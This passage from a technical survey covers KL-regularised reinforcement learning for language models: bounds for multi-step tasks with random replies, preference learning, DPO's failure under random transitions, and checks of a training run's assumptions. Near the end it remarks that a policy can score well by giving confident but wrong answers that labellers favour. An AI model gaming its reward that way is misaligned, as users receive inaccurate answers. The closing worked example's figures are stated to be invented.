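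Developers with an automatic checker can label steps themselves. They generate several completions from each partial solution and use the share that succeeds to estimate the value of the latest step. Jia and colleagues prove that the right reward for a step is its advantage, the change in expected success that it causes, and that using expected success instead can lead to the wrong policy. In the two-token example, suppose response 01 had a reward of 0.95 instead of 0.4. Adding up expected rewards under the reference policy would give 01 a total of 1.525 and the better response, 11, only 1.1. Advantages add up to the true reward minus a constant, so they keep the right order. But if none of the completions succeeds, every estimated advantage is zero, and the model can't learn from the step labels.

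## Tasks with many steps and a random environment: how the bounds grow

A support agent built on a language model may ask a customer to try a repair and wait for the answer before deciding what to write next. A coding agent runs a program and reads its output. In both tasks, the next state depends partly on a response the agent cannot predict. The equality between the bandit problem and the token-by-token problem relied on deterministic transitions, so it does not hold here.

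Part of the bandit analysis survives. The link between suboptimality and KL divergence over whole trajectories still holds, and the optimal policy keeps its Gibbs form at each step, with Q*(s,a) in place of the reward:

Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V*(s′)],

where s′ is the random next state and V* is the soft value defined earlier. The average over s′ is new. To compute it, the learner has to know how likely each reply is, so it must estimate transitions as well as rewards. Errors also accumulate, because an error in V* at a late step enters Q* at every earlier step that leads there.

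The distribution over whole trajectories also loses its Gibbs form. Let R(τ) be the total reward of a trajectory τ that starts in state s_1. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, uses a telescoping sum that, for a fixed number of steps, gives

P*(τ) / P_0(τ) = exp( η [ R(τ) − V*(s_1) + Σ_h ξ_h ] ), with ξ_h = E[V*(s_{h+1})] − V*(s_{h+1}).

Here P* and P_0 are the probabilities of τ under the optimal and reference policies, and ξ_h measures how much worse the reply at step h was than expected. If replies are deterministic, every ξ_h is zero and the formula is the Gibbs policy over whole responses. If they are random, several worse-than-expected replies can push the ratio far above the limit set by the range of the reward. Proofs that bound this ratio by e^η for rewards between 0 and 1 therefore no longer work.

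### The optimal policy is not the exact posterior

When the environment's replies are random, KL-penalised training performs only approximate Bayesian inference. The exact posterior over trajectories is proportional to P_0(τ) exp(ηR(τ)). It changes the probabilities of the environment's replies as well as those of the agent's actions, so no policy can produce it. The optimal policy gives a variational posterior, which is the closest distribution to the exact posterior in KL divergence among those that leave the replies' probabilities unchanged.

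Suppose the support agent can either offer a workaround, with reward 0.5, or suggest a repair. The repair has reward 1 for the 10% of customers it works for and reward 0 for the rest. The reference policy chooses each option half the time, and η = 10.

| Outcome | Under the optimal policy | Under the exact posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Workaround | 0.982 | 0.063 |
| Repair that works | 0.002 | 0.936 |
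| Repair that fails | 0.016 | 0.0004 |

Under the posterior, the repair nearly always works. An agent that chose actions with the posterior's probabilities would suggest the repair 94% of the time and fail with nine customers in ten. Its regularised value would be 0.08, compared with 0.43 for the optimal policy and 0.30 for the untrained model.

As Liu explains, exact inference replaces the average E[V(s′)] with (1/η) log E[exp(ηV(s′))]. For the repair, this raises the value from 0.10 to 0.77. The exponential gives great weight to rare successes, which also makes the posterior hard to learn. In Liu's "jackpot" example, one action either never gives a reward or gives about H in total with probability e^(−ηH/2), while the alternative always gives about H/4. The exact posterior favours the first action if it can give the reward and the alternative if it can't, so a learner needs enough samples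 to have had a realistic chance of seeing the reward. At η = 10 and H = 10, even 10²¹ samples of each state–action pair are too few to estimate the posterior's choice reliably. The optimal policy is practically the same in both cases, because it depends on the average reward, which such a rare success hardly changes.

### The cost of learning the transitions

Liu's main result gives the number of samples needed to learn the optimal policy when the task has K state–action pairs. The process ends after each step with a fixed probability, the effective horizon H is the average number of steps, and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. The learner draws the same number of next states for every pair, treats the observed frequencies as the true transition probabilities, and computes the optimal policy for them. With high probability this takes on the order of

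K H³ / (ε max(ε, 1/η)) + K H

samples, up to logarithms. The first term equals ηKH³/ε when ε is below 1/η and KH³/ε² otherwise, so the two rates of the bandit problem both return with a factor of H³. No algorithm can improve on the first term in the worst case, even one that chooses where to sample, as long as ε is below a small constant times the smaller of H and ηH². Some upper limit on ε is unavoidable, since the reference policy is always within ηH³/8 of the optimum without any data.

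The hard problem used to prove the lower bound shows where the H³ comes from. An agent chooses between two states, each of which gives a reward of 1 per step until it ends. Each ends with probability about 1/H per step, but the probabilities differ by a small amount Δ.

1. A difference of Δ in the ending probability changes the total reward by about H²Δ, because the agent faces the same risk about H times.
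2. With N samples per pair, the learner cannot detect a difference below about 1/√(HN). The corresponding gap in total reward is √(H³/N).
3. As in the bandit problem, failing to tell which option is better costs about η times the squared gap under a strong penalty and about half the gap under a weak one. The loss is therefore of order ηH³/N or √(H³/N).

The table works this out for a penalty weight of 1/η = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, without constants and logarithms.

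| Problem | Samples per state–action pair | H = 10 | H = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, for comparison | η/ε | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Many steps, with the penalty | ηH³/ε | 1 million | 1 billion |
| Many steps, without a penalty | H³/ε² | 10 million | 10 billion |
| Many steps, total reward at most 1 | ηH/ε | 10,000 | 100,000 |

The penalty reduces the bound by a factor of 10 at either horizon, and making the task ten times longer multiplies the bound by 1,000. Earlier guarantees for the penalised problem grew as the smaller of KH³/ε² and ηKH⁵/ε, so in both columns they were no better than the figures without a penalty.

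Much of the growth comes from letting the total reward grow with H. The last row instead assumes that each step's reward is at most 1/H. Multiplying all rewards, the penalty weight and ε by H turns this into Liu's problem, and the bound becomes ηKH/ε. A task in which the customer gives one rating between 0 and 1 at the end is closer to this row, so using H³ for it would overstate how much a long horizon increases the number of samples needed.

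These are worst-case figures. For a random problem with 10 states and three actions per state, at η = 10 and H = 10, Liu measured an average loss of about 0.00005 with 10,000 samples per pair, whereas ηH³/N equals 1. Samples matter most at noisy transitions that the optimal policy keeps returning to. On three test problems, sampling these more often reduced the loss by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6. If no noisy transition can recur within a trajectory, the large-sample loss grows only as H². Conversations have this property when the state includes the whole history, but K then counts every possible partial conversation, so a bound proportional to K is useless for free text.

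The theorem assumes that the rewards are known and that the learner can sample the next state from any state and action. For a support agent, such sampling means repeatedly returning a customer to any point in the conversation and getting a new reply, which is possible only with a simulated customer. The theorem also uses no preferences, so its bound covers only the samples needed to learn how the environment responds.

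### Learning from real interactions

An online learner has to reach a state before it can learn about it. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* extends its optimistic bandit algorithm to tasks with many steps. In each episode, the learner works backwards from the last step, fitting Q-values to past data and adding a bonus for uncertainty. It then acts with the Gibbs policy for the resulting Q-values.

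The proof changes the policy one step at a time. Let π^(h) follow the learned policy for the first h steps and the optimal policy afterwards. Two successive policies in this sequence differ at a single step, so the difference in their values is a bandit loss with Q* as the reward. The squared-error argument for optimistic estimates then applies:

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ η Σ_h E_π̂[(Q̂_h − Q*_h)²].

The error Q̂_h − Q*_h is at most the expected sum of the new errors made at step h and later. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of a sum of up to H errors is at most H times the sum of their squares. Each new error also enters the bounds for its own step and all earlier ones, which is up to H steps. The total is therefore at most ηH² times the sum of the squared new errors. When Q* lies between 0 and 1, the regret is of order ηH²d log N log T, where d is the sum of the eluder dimensions of all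 H steps and N measures the size of the function classes.

If each step's reward can reach 1, rescaling multiplies the bound by H² at a fixed η. For linear problems with d features, *Achieving Logarithmic Regret in KL-Regularized Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Nayak, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the resulting regret as ηH⁵d³ log²T. A different method, from *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023), needs on the order of ηH⁵S²A/ε samples with S states and A actions. The best possible power of H is still unknown. Liu cites a 2023 conjecture that about ηH²SA/ε episodes are enough, which would match the H³ rate if each episode counts as H samples.

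Besides realisability, the regret bound also requires Bellman completeness. This means that for any value estimate the learner uses for step h + 1, the class for step h must contain the Q-values that follow from it. The condition can fail even when the class contains Q*. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) allow a limited violation in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* and add a term for it to the regret bound. Their algorithm needs the size of the violation as an input, and their theorem for many steps assumes without proof that its confidence intervals are valid.

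### Learning from a fixed set of trajectories

Offline, the data have to cover every state and action that the optimal policy uses. Hao and colleagues analyse Q-learning, which updates one value after each observed transition. Their pessimistic version needs on the order of

η H⁷ S A C* / ε

transitions, where C* compares how often the optimal policy and the data-collecting policy reach each state and action. Without pessimism the bound contains H⁸ and a factor of e^(ηH(H+1)). At step h the remaining reward can be as large as H − h + 1, so two Gibbs policies can differ by a factor of e^(2η(H−h+1)), and the product of these factors over all steps is e^(ηH(H+1)). With ten steps, it is about 60,000 at η = 0.1 and 10⁴⁸ at η = 1.

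In the offline follow-up, Liu proves that for small ε, any method needs on the order of KCH³/(ε max(ε, 1/η)) samples in the worst case, where C is the coverage ratio. A pessimistic method matches this up to logarithms when 1/η is at least 1.4H. This requires a very strong penalty, with η at most 0.07 when H = 10. For weaker penalties, the method's rate is proportional to H⁴, or H³ once the dataset is large enough. At η = 10, ε = 0.01 and H = 10, the H⁴ rate gives about 10 million samples per pair and unit of coverage, compared with 10 billion for Hao and colleagues. Hao and colleagues allow transition probabilities to change from step to step, which gives the learner more to estimate and accounts for part of the difference.

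Liu also asks how well data from the reference policy cover the optimal one. Suppose the agent needs several pieces of information from a customer, asks for each with probability 1/2 under the reference policy, and gets an answer half the time. The optimal policy asks somewhat more often at each stage. The ratio between the two policies' chances of collecting everything then grows exponentially with the number of stages, while the total reward stays within the same range. However, the loss of coverage follows a power law. If the optimal policy produces some event with probability p, the reference policy produces it with probability at least

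e^(−2.75ηH) p^(1+6ηH).

For ηH = 0.1, an event that occurs 1% of the time under the optimal policy occurs at least 0.05% of the time in the reference data. For ηH = 100 (for example, η = 10 and H = 10), the guarantee is too weak to be useful. Liu proves that a loss of this kind can increase the number of samples needed by a power of 1/ε when 1/η is at least H. With the proof's constants, however, the increase becomes large only when H/ε exceeds about 10 million.

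Pessimism still matters under a weak penalty. Liu constructs a problem with one good common action and about n/H rare ones, where n is the dataset size. The reference policy tries each rare action about once. A constant fraction of these actions succeed on their only trial, so they look better than the common action. A learner without pessimism gives them at least half of its probability and loses about 9% of the maximum total reward on average. A pessimistic learner's loss shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows.

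### Two players in a changing environment

In a Markov game, two players act in a shared environment, and both players' actions affect the payoffs and the next state. The algorithm of Nayak and colleagues works backwards through the steps, fits the payoffs and future values, and solves a KL-regularised game at each state. To collect data, one player follows the estimated equilibrium while the other plays an optimistic best response to it, and then they swap roles. The bonus is larger than ordinary optimism requires. With d known features, the regret is of order

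min( η d³ H⁷ log²T, d^(3/2) H³ √T ).

This converts to ηd³H⁷/ε or d³H⁶/ε² episodes, whichever is smaller. The first is smaller only when ε is below 1/(ηH), which is 0.01 at η = H = 10. An earlier method by Yang and colleagues needs about d²H³/ε² episodes, counting only its leading term. For d = 10 and the same η and H, the new bound improves on that only when ε is below 10⁻⁶. The result shows that logarithmic regret is possible in such games, but the powers of H in its bound outweigh the benefit at ordinary accuracies.

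For fixed data, *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) obtains a 1/ε rate without pessimism under unilateral coverage, the condition used earlier for one-step games. In the proof, the gain from deviating is again expressed as a KL divergence between a policy and its best response, now at every step and state. Liu points out that the analysis multiplies likelihood ratios across steps, which produces the exponential factor in Hao and colleagues' bound.

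Neither result quite fits the case where a judge compares conversations from two language models. Each model talks to its own user, so neither model's messages affect the other's state, and the payoff arrives only when both conversations end. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) calls this a factored Markov game. The players must also use restricted policies, since neither model has access to the other's conversation when it replies.

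### Comparing whole conversations

Now suppose that a reward R exists and labellers compare complete trajectories, preferring τ1 to τ2 with probability σ(R(τ1) − R(τ2)). According to Wang and colleagues, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021) studied this problem for MDPs with few states or a linear structure and assumed that the total reward is linear in features of the trajectory. Chen and colleagues (2022) allowed cyclic preferences, but their algorithm is too slow to run even with few states.

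Wang and colleagues instead connect the labeller to an existing reinforcement learning algorithm. Their interface answers the algorithm's requests for rewards as follows:

1. Run a random policy once and keep the resulting trajectory, τ0, as a baseline.
2. When the algorithm asks for the reward of a trajectory τ, check whether all the candidate rewards that fit past labels nearly agree on R(τ) − R(τ0). If they do, return that difference without using a label.
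3. Otherwise, have labellers compare τ with τ0 many times, convert the win rate into a reward difference, and return it.
4. Discard the candidate rewards that no longer fit the recorded differences.

The algorithm needs as many interactions with the environment as it would with true rewards. The number of labels is of order

d² / (α² g²),

where d is the eluder dimension of the reward class and α is the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the range of reward differences. The tolerance g is the largest reward error that the algorithm can withstand. For small MDPs it is about ε/H, which gives d²H²/(α²ε²) labels. Nothing in this formula depends on how hard the transitions are to learn, so a developer can learn about users' replies from unlabelled conversations and save the labels for judging quality.

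The horizon increases the bound most through the slope α, which plays the role of γ in the earlier bounds, so 1/α² grows exponentially with the range of the total reward. The interface also makes the comparisons lopsided, because a good policy soon beats the one random trajectory nearly every time. The goal here is to maximise reward, with no KL penalty. A KL-regularised algorithm with the same tolerance could also use the interface, but the number of labels would still grow as 1/ε², because the reduction converts reward errors into losses linearly.

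Ren and Xie's offline result for whole-trajectory labels has no KL penalty either, but *Demonstration-Regularized RL* combines a KL-regularised MDP with a reward model for whole trajectories.

Random replies also cause a problem for direct preference optimisation. Its implicit reward for a conversation is the sum of the log-ratios of the agent's tokens, because the user's replies have the same probabilities under both policies and cancel. By the formula for P*/P_0, this sum equals the true reward, up to a constant for each prompt, only if the luck terms ξ_h are zero.

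Suppose a repair is worth 10 when it works, which it does for 40% of customers, and 0 when it fails, while a workaround is always worth 3. The repair is worth more on average, 4 against 3. But it wins only 43% of comparisons between finished conversations, because it nearly always beats the workaround when it works and nearly always loses when it fails. DPO's implicit reward cannot depend on whether the repair worked, so DPO fits a reward difference of −0.29 between the repair and the workaround and favours the workaround. A separate reward model can use the customer's last message to learn that a successful repair is worth much more, and reinforcement learning then averages over customers. When rewards span a narrower range, the sigmoid is nearly straight and the error is small.

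Multi-turn theory has mostly avoided this problem by learning rewards and transitions separately or by assuming deterministic transitions. *Logarithmic Regret* puts the multi-turn preference method of Xiong and colleagues (2024) in the first group and XPO in the second. It gives the sample complexity of the multi-turn method as

d_R log N_R / ε² + H d_P log N_P / ε,

where d_R and N_R describe the reward class and d_P and N_P the class of transition models, leaving out the effect of the sigmoid's slope. If the two classes are equally complex and ε = 0.01, the transitions account for a tenth as many samples as the reward at H = 10 and the same number at H = 100. The analysis treats the KL penalty as ordinary theory does, so the reward term keeps the slow rate.

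Nayak and colleagues place the multi-turn work of Shani and colleagues (2024) among methods that handle possibly cyclic preferences by seeking an equilibrium through self-play. They note that the analyses showing faster convergence under a KL penalty assume known payoffs, and so don't bound the number of labels needed. Wang and colleagues study unknown preferences, but without a KL penalty. When the judge looks only at the final state, such as whether the booking is correct, each player can independently run a standard algorithm for changing rewards. When the whole conversation matters, Wang and colleagues use an optimistic maximum-likelihood method instead.

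### What carries over from the bandit problem

The bounds in the table are for rewards of up to 1 per step and omit constants and most logarithms. "None known" means that none of the work described above gives a bound.

| Result for a single response | With many steps and random replies | Price or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Loss is (1/η) times a KL divergence from the optimum | Carries over to distributions over trajectories | None |
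| Optimal policy has the Gibbs form | Carries over at each step, with Q* as the reward | The learner must estimate transitions |
| Rate of η/ε, or 1/ε² under a weak penalty | Carries over, with a matching lower bound (Liu) | H³ per state–action pair, with known rewards and free sampling |
| Logarithmic regret from optimism | Carries over with observed rewards (*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*) | ηH⁵d³ for linear problems, and Bellman completeness |
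| Offline η/ε rate with pessimism | Carries over with observed rewards (Liu; Hao and colleagues) | H³ if 1/η is at least 1.4H, otherwise H⁴; H⁷ for Q-learning |
| Offline η/ε rate without pessimism | Carries over for Q-learning (Hao and colleagues) | H⁸ e^(ηH(H+1)) |
| Logarithmic regret in a game | Carries over with observed payoffs (Nayak and colleagues) | ηd³H⁷ |
| Learning a reward from comparisons | Carries over without a KL penalty (Wang and colleagues) | H²/ε² labels, times a factor exponential in the range of the total reward |
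| Probability ratio limited by the reward range | Fails; a power law replaces it (Liu) | Useful only when ηH is small |
| DPO recovers the optimal policy | Fails in general | Exact when replies are deterministic |
| Logarithmic regret from greedy sampling | None known | – |
| η/ε labels for general preferences | None known for whole conversations | – |

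## Checking a guarantee against a real training run

The sample size in a theorem applies to a training run only if the run meets the theorem's assumptions. A developer can test most of these assumptions with a few thousand extra labels. Realisability is the first one to test, because more data cannot fix a run that violates it.

### Is the true reward in the class?

Hong and colleagues work out what happens when it is not. Let ζ be the largest error, over all prompts and responses, of the best candidate in the learner's class. Their bandit algorithm adds ζ to the usual optimistic bonus, and its regret is of order

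η [ d_E log(NT/δ) + Tζ² ],

where N is the number of candidates and d_E the eluder dimension. After dividing by T, the first term shrinks as data accumulate, but the second stays at ηζ². At η = 10 and ζ = 0.05 this floor is 0.025, leaving out constants, so the bound cannot support a target of 0.01 at any sample size. That target needs ζ below about 0.03. In a task with H steps, the floor rises to ηH³ζ².

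If ζ is unknown, Hong and colleagues suggest running the algorithm with a range of guesses and using a second procedure to choose among them. Their theorem covers ratings with light-tailed noise. They warn that a KL penalty may not protect against heavy-tailed reward errors, where very large mistakes are more common.

Nobody can measure ζ directly, because it is a maximum over every possible response, but a developer can measure an average error. Labellers judge each of a few hundred pairs twenty times, and the developer compares the observed win rates with the reward model's predictions. The developer then repeats the comparison with a reward model trained on half the data. Estimation error shrinks as the data grow, so if both reward models have the same error, that suggests the class is too small.

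Accuracy on single labels is a poor substitute. Ye and colleagues report an accuracy of about 70% for Bradley–Terry reward models, and Xiong and colleagues give a similar figure for agreement between people. If people agree 70% of the time and every pair is equally hard, a perfect reward model would match 82% of labels. If people always agree on 40% of pairs and choose at random on the rest, a perfect model would match only 70%. An accuracy of 70% could therefore be the best possible or 12 points below it.

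Another test is to fit a larger class to the same data. Ye and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry reward model and a general preference model from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 checkpoint. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, a test of how well models rank answers, the preference model scored 94.8% and the reward model 87.8%. On the other parts, their scores were within two points. The reward class may have been too narrow for reasoning, but the training data contained little mathematics or code, so the preference model may instead have generalised better.

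### Do the data cover the policy?

The probability ratios above e^25 mentioned earlier, which Ye and colleagues also cite, compare a model with itself before and after training. Two different models can be much further apart. Ye and colleagues considered using Google's Gemma-7B-it to collect data for training the smaller Gemma-2B-it. On 15,000 prompts, the average KL divergence between the two was 456.4, which corresponds to a typical probability ratio of about 10^198. Over a 400-token response, that is a factor of only about three per token.

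Such ratios make many offline bounds too large to be useful. With C* = e^25, η = 10 and ε = 0.01, the pessimistic offline bound ηC*/ε is 7 × 10^13 comparisons, not counting the factor for the reward class. This is why Ye and colleagues doubt that any fixed dataset has the coverage their theorem needs.

That conclusion may be too strong. The coefficient in their theorem compares errors in win rates, and the probability ratio is only an upper limit on it. Kim and colleagues use a coefficient based on features, defined as the smallest C for which the features' covariance under the target policy is at most C times their covariance under the data policy, in every direction. This C never exceeds the largest probability ratio and may be far smaller. Suppose two models give equally accurate and equally long answers, but one begins every answer with "Certainly" and the other never does. The probability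 ratio is infinite, but C is 1 if the reward depends only on accuracy and length. Much of the divergence between the Gemma models could also come from wording that labellers ignore, but we can't tell from the KL figure alone.

A developer can estimate C by using the reward model's last hidden layer as the features. A large value is a clear warning of poor coverage, but a small value is weaker evidence of good coverage, because the reward model learned its features from the old data and may have none for a fault that appears only in new responses. The earlier check with fresh labels on the new policy's responses is therefore still necessary. It should compare predicted win rates with observed ones, since accuracy can fall simply because the new responses are closer in quality.

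### Did training reach the policy in the theorem?

The bounds assume that training returns the exact Gibbs policy of the learned reward r̂, or the exact Nash policy in a game. For a Gibbs policy, the quantity

g(x,a) = r̂(x,a) − (1/η) log( π(a|x)/π0(a|x) )

is the same for every response to a prompt. A developer can sample ten responses per prompt from the trained policy and see how much g varies. The value lost under the learned reward is (1/η) log E_π[exp(η(g − E_π g))], or about (η/2) times the variance of g when the variance is small. At η = 10, a standard deviation of 0.1 costs about 0.05. The check misses good responses that the policy has stopped producing, so a policy that has lost its variety can still pass.

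Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, report more visible failures. Their DPO runs often diverged suddenly, and the model's token choices became much less random during online training on mathematics.

The code sometimes optimises a different objective from the one in the theorem. Kim and colleagues point out that some iterative methods measure the KL penalty against the previous round's policy instead of the original one. After K exact rounds the policy is proportional to π0 exp(Kηr), so three rounds at η = 10 give the optimum for η = 30. Ye and colleagues divided log-probabilities by response length in their experiments because the ordinary version did not converge. Their penalty therefore limited drift per token, whereas the theorem's penalty covers the whole response.

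Rejection sampling avoids training but can need about 22,000 draws per accepted response at η = 10. Xiong and colleagues raise the acceptance rate above a third by increasing η in stages and sampling each stage's responses from the previous stage's policy.

### Are the labels and prompts stable?

The theorems assume that the preference probabilities never change. To test this, a developer can send 500 old pairs to the labellers again, half of them with the responses in reverse order. At an agreement rate of 70%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so a 6-point fall in agreement between two such batches would be noticeable. Response order matters especially when a model does the labelling. Ye and colleagues randomised it when training their preference model, and Xiong and colleagues had GPT-4 judge each pair in both orders.

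The theorems also assume that prompts in use come from the same distribution as prompts in training. Because suboptimality is never negative on any prompt, a guarantee of ε on the training distribution becomes kε in use if no kind of prompt is more than k times as common in use as in training. With k = 20, a guarantee of 0.01 becomes 0.2. Training can make a model worse on prompts outside the training distribution. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained a model only on ordinary user requests, its accuracy on Math500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, fell from 47.4% to 35.0%.

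Raw scores on new prompts can mislead unless they are compared with a baseline. When Xiong and colleagues tested their models on prompts from another dataset, offline DPO's average reward fell from 2.15 to 1.71, while their hybrid method's fell only from 2.67 to 2.46. They treat the smaller drop as a sign of robustness. But the average reward of the model without preference training also fell, from 0.27 to −0.21, so DPO's gain over that model was 1.88 on the original dataset's prompts and 1.92 on the new ones.

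### Which η belongs in the formula?

Kim and colleagues report that developers usually set the penalty weight between 0.01 and 0.1, so η is between 10 and 100. After the rescaling described earlier, a theorem for rewards between 0 and 1 applies with ηR in place of η, where R is the actual reward range. A Gibbs policy's log-ratio to the reference policy is at most ηR, so a KL divergence of 25 implies that ηR is at least 25, if training reached the Gibbs policy exactly. With 25 in place of η, the factor e^(2η) in the greedy bound is about 5 × 10^21.

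The divergence also allows a direct check of the result. The regularised value rises only if the true reward gain exceeds KL/η. If the gain is no larger than that, the untrained model was at least as good in regularised value, the measure the theorem uses.

### What the early experiments tested

The 2023 and 2024 papers supported their theory with language-model experiments. In both, another model acted as the labeller, and the new method ran for three rounds of training.

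Hybrid training earned a higher average reward than offline DPO in Xiong and colleagues' comparison on a 3-billion-parameter model, described earlier. GPT-4 preferred the hybrid model's answers on 42 of 100 prompts and DPO's on 13, with ties on the rest. The hybrid model's answers grew longer each round but ended only slightly longer than DPO's. Length mattered more in a follow-up with Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, whose win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 30.5% to 24.2% after a correction for length.

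Ye and colleagues also started from Zephyr and used 60,000 prompts, with an 8-billion-parameter preference model as the labeller. The starting model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 4.63%. Offline DPO reached 9.33%, offline IPO 9.36%, and the online method 17.67%.

Neither paper tested the exploration step in its online theorem. The 3-billion-parameter hybrid run drew its second response from the reference policy, as the hybrid theorem allows. The Zephyr runs replaced the enhancer with the best of eight responses (Xiong and colleagues) or four (Ye and colleagues), which favours high scores over uncertainty. The results support retraining on fresh responses but provide little evidence about the value of seeking uncertain ones. They also can't show whether the loss falls as 1/n or 1/√n, which would require runs with different numbers of labels.

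### Controlled comparisons since 2025

Lanchantin and colleagues varied how often the model generating the training responses received the latest weights: never, every few steps or every step. A reward model scored answers to user requests, and an automatic checker scored answers to mathematics problems. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's own responses with a fixed set written by other models. PairRM, a small preference model, labelled both sets.

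| Model and test | Before training | Fixed responses | Fresh responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 (Lanchantin and colleagues) | 27.3% | 53.2% | 83.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Math500 (Lanchantin and colleagues) | 47.4% | 53.7% | 58.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 (Sun and colleagues) | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B, AlpacaEval 2 (Sun and colleagues) | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
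| Phi-2, AlpacaEval 2 (Sun and colleagues) | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

All AlpacaEval figures are length-corrected, and those from Sun and colleagues are for one round of training. Lanchantin and colleagues got 81.6% when they updated the generating model every ten steps, nearly as good as when they updated it every step. The size of the online advantage is less certain, because it was 30 points with one GPT-4 judge and 22 with another, and the reward model was biased towards long answers.

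Zephyr and Phi-2 did worse with fresh responses. But after a first round on fixed responses, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from its own responses and 3.0 from more fixed ones. Sun and colleagues conclude that models need diverse data early and high-quality data later. Coverage offers a similar explanation, since a weak model rarely produces the good responses it needs to learn from. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), a lightly trained Mistral model likewise learned more from a much stronger model's responses than from its own, while models with more prior training learned less.

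The advantage of fresh responses is therefore clearest when the fixed ones come from the starting model, as they did for Lanchantin and colleagues. The type of task also matters, but the evidence conflicts. *SIMPLEMIX* found most of the benefit in tasks with a correct answer, but the table shows a larger gap on open-ended requests. In 2026 experiments, Kim and colleagues also found that on-policy DPO beat off-policy DPO and improved steadily from round to round.

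Fresh responses can help even without new human labels. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) trained models offline and online to summarise Reddit posts, using the same starting checkpoint, human comparisons, loss and hyperparameters for both. In the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries per prompt, and a reward model trained on the existing comparisons picked the best and worst for DPO. GPT-4o preferred the online model's summaries.

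Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods reach the same policy if the policy and reward classes can represent the same rewards and training is exact. They suggest that a reward is easier to learn than the policy it implies. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked good summaries about as well as a full-sized one. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples make optimisation easier. It makes sense to try fresh responses scored by the existing reward model before paying for new labels.

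### What a small ε does not promise

The theorems take the true reward to be the one that the labels reflect. If labellers prefer a confident tone to accuracy, a policy can reach ε = 0 by giving confident but wrong answers. Ye and colleagues note that labellers may be unrepresentative, or may make mistakes because they lack time, attention or care. When a model supplies the labels, the policy learns that model's preferences.

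A small ε is also no evidence that η was well chosen, because each η has its own optimal policy and ε measures the distance from that policy. Ye and colleagues chose η by search. With offline IPO, penalty weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 gave win rates of 71%, 80% and 88% against the starting model, so they used 0.1, the weakest penalty they tried. But win rate does not penalise drift from the starting model, so choosing η by win rate favours weak penalties, whatever the reason for having a penalty.

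### A worked example

Suppose a company trains a support assistant at η = 10 on 100,000 comparisons of the reference policy's answers and wants ε = 0.2. The figures in this example are invented.

1. **Realisability.** The typical error in reward differences is 0.3, whether the reward model learns from 50,000 comparisons or 100,000. The variance of the error on one response is half of 0.3², or 0.045, so the loss is about (η/2) × 0.045 = 0.23. This alone exceeds the target.
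2. **Coverage.** The trained policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is 30, a typical ratio of 10^13, so bounds based on probability ratios are useless. The feature-based coefficient is only 12. But on pairs from the new policy, the reward model expects its favourites to win 80% of the time, and they win 65%.
3. **Exact planning.** The standard deviation of g is 0.15, which costs about another 0.11.
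4. **Labels.** Agreement on repeated pairs is 71% at the start and 70% at the end, which is no cause for concern.
5. **Prompts.** Billing disputes make up 2% of training prompts but 10% of real ones, so any guarantee weakens by up to a factor of five.
6. **Scale.** Fitted rewards span 4 units. A theorem for rewards between 0 and 1 therefore needs η = 40 and ε = 0.05, which is in the slow regime.

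No bound supports the target, so the company measures the result directly. It collects 500 labels comparing each saved checkpoint with the one before, starting from the reference policy. It converts the win rates to log-odds and adds them up, assuming the reward gap is similar across prompts.

| Checkpoint | Win rate against the previous one | Total reward gain | KL from the reference policy | Change in regularised value |
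|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 1.10 | 4 | +0.70 |
| Second | 70% | 1.95 | 12 | +0.75 |
| Final | 62% | 2.44 | 30 | −0.56 |

The standard error of the final reward gain is about 0.17, so the final model is clearly worse than the untrained one at η = 10. The first two checkpoints are too close to tell apart. Labellers still prefer the final model. A company that wants to release it for that reason is in effect choosing a larger η.
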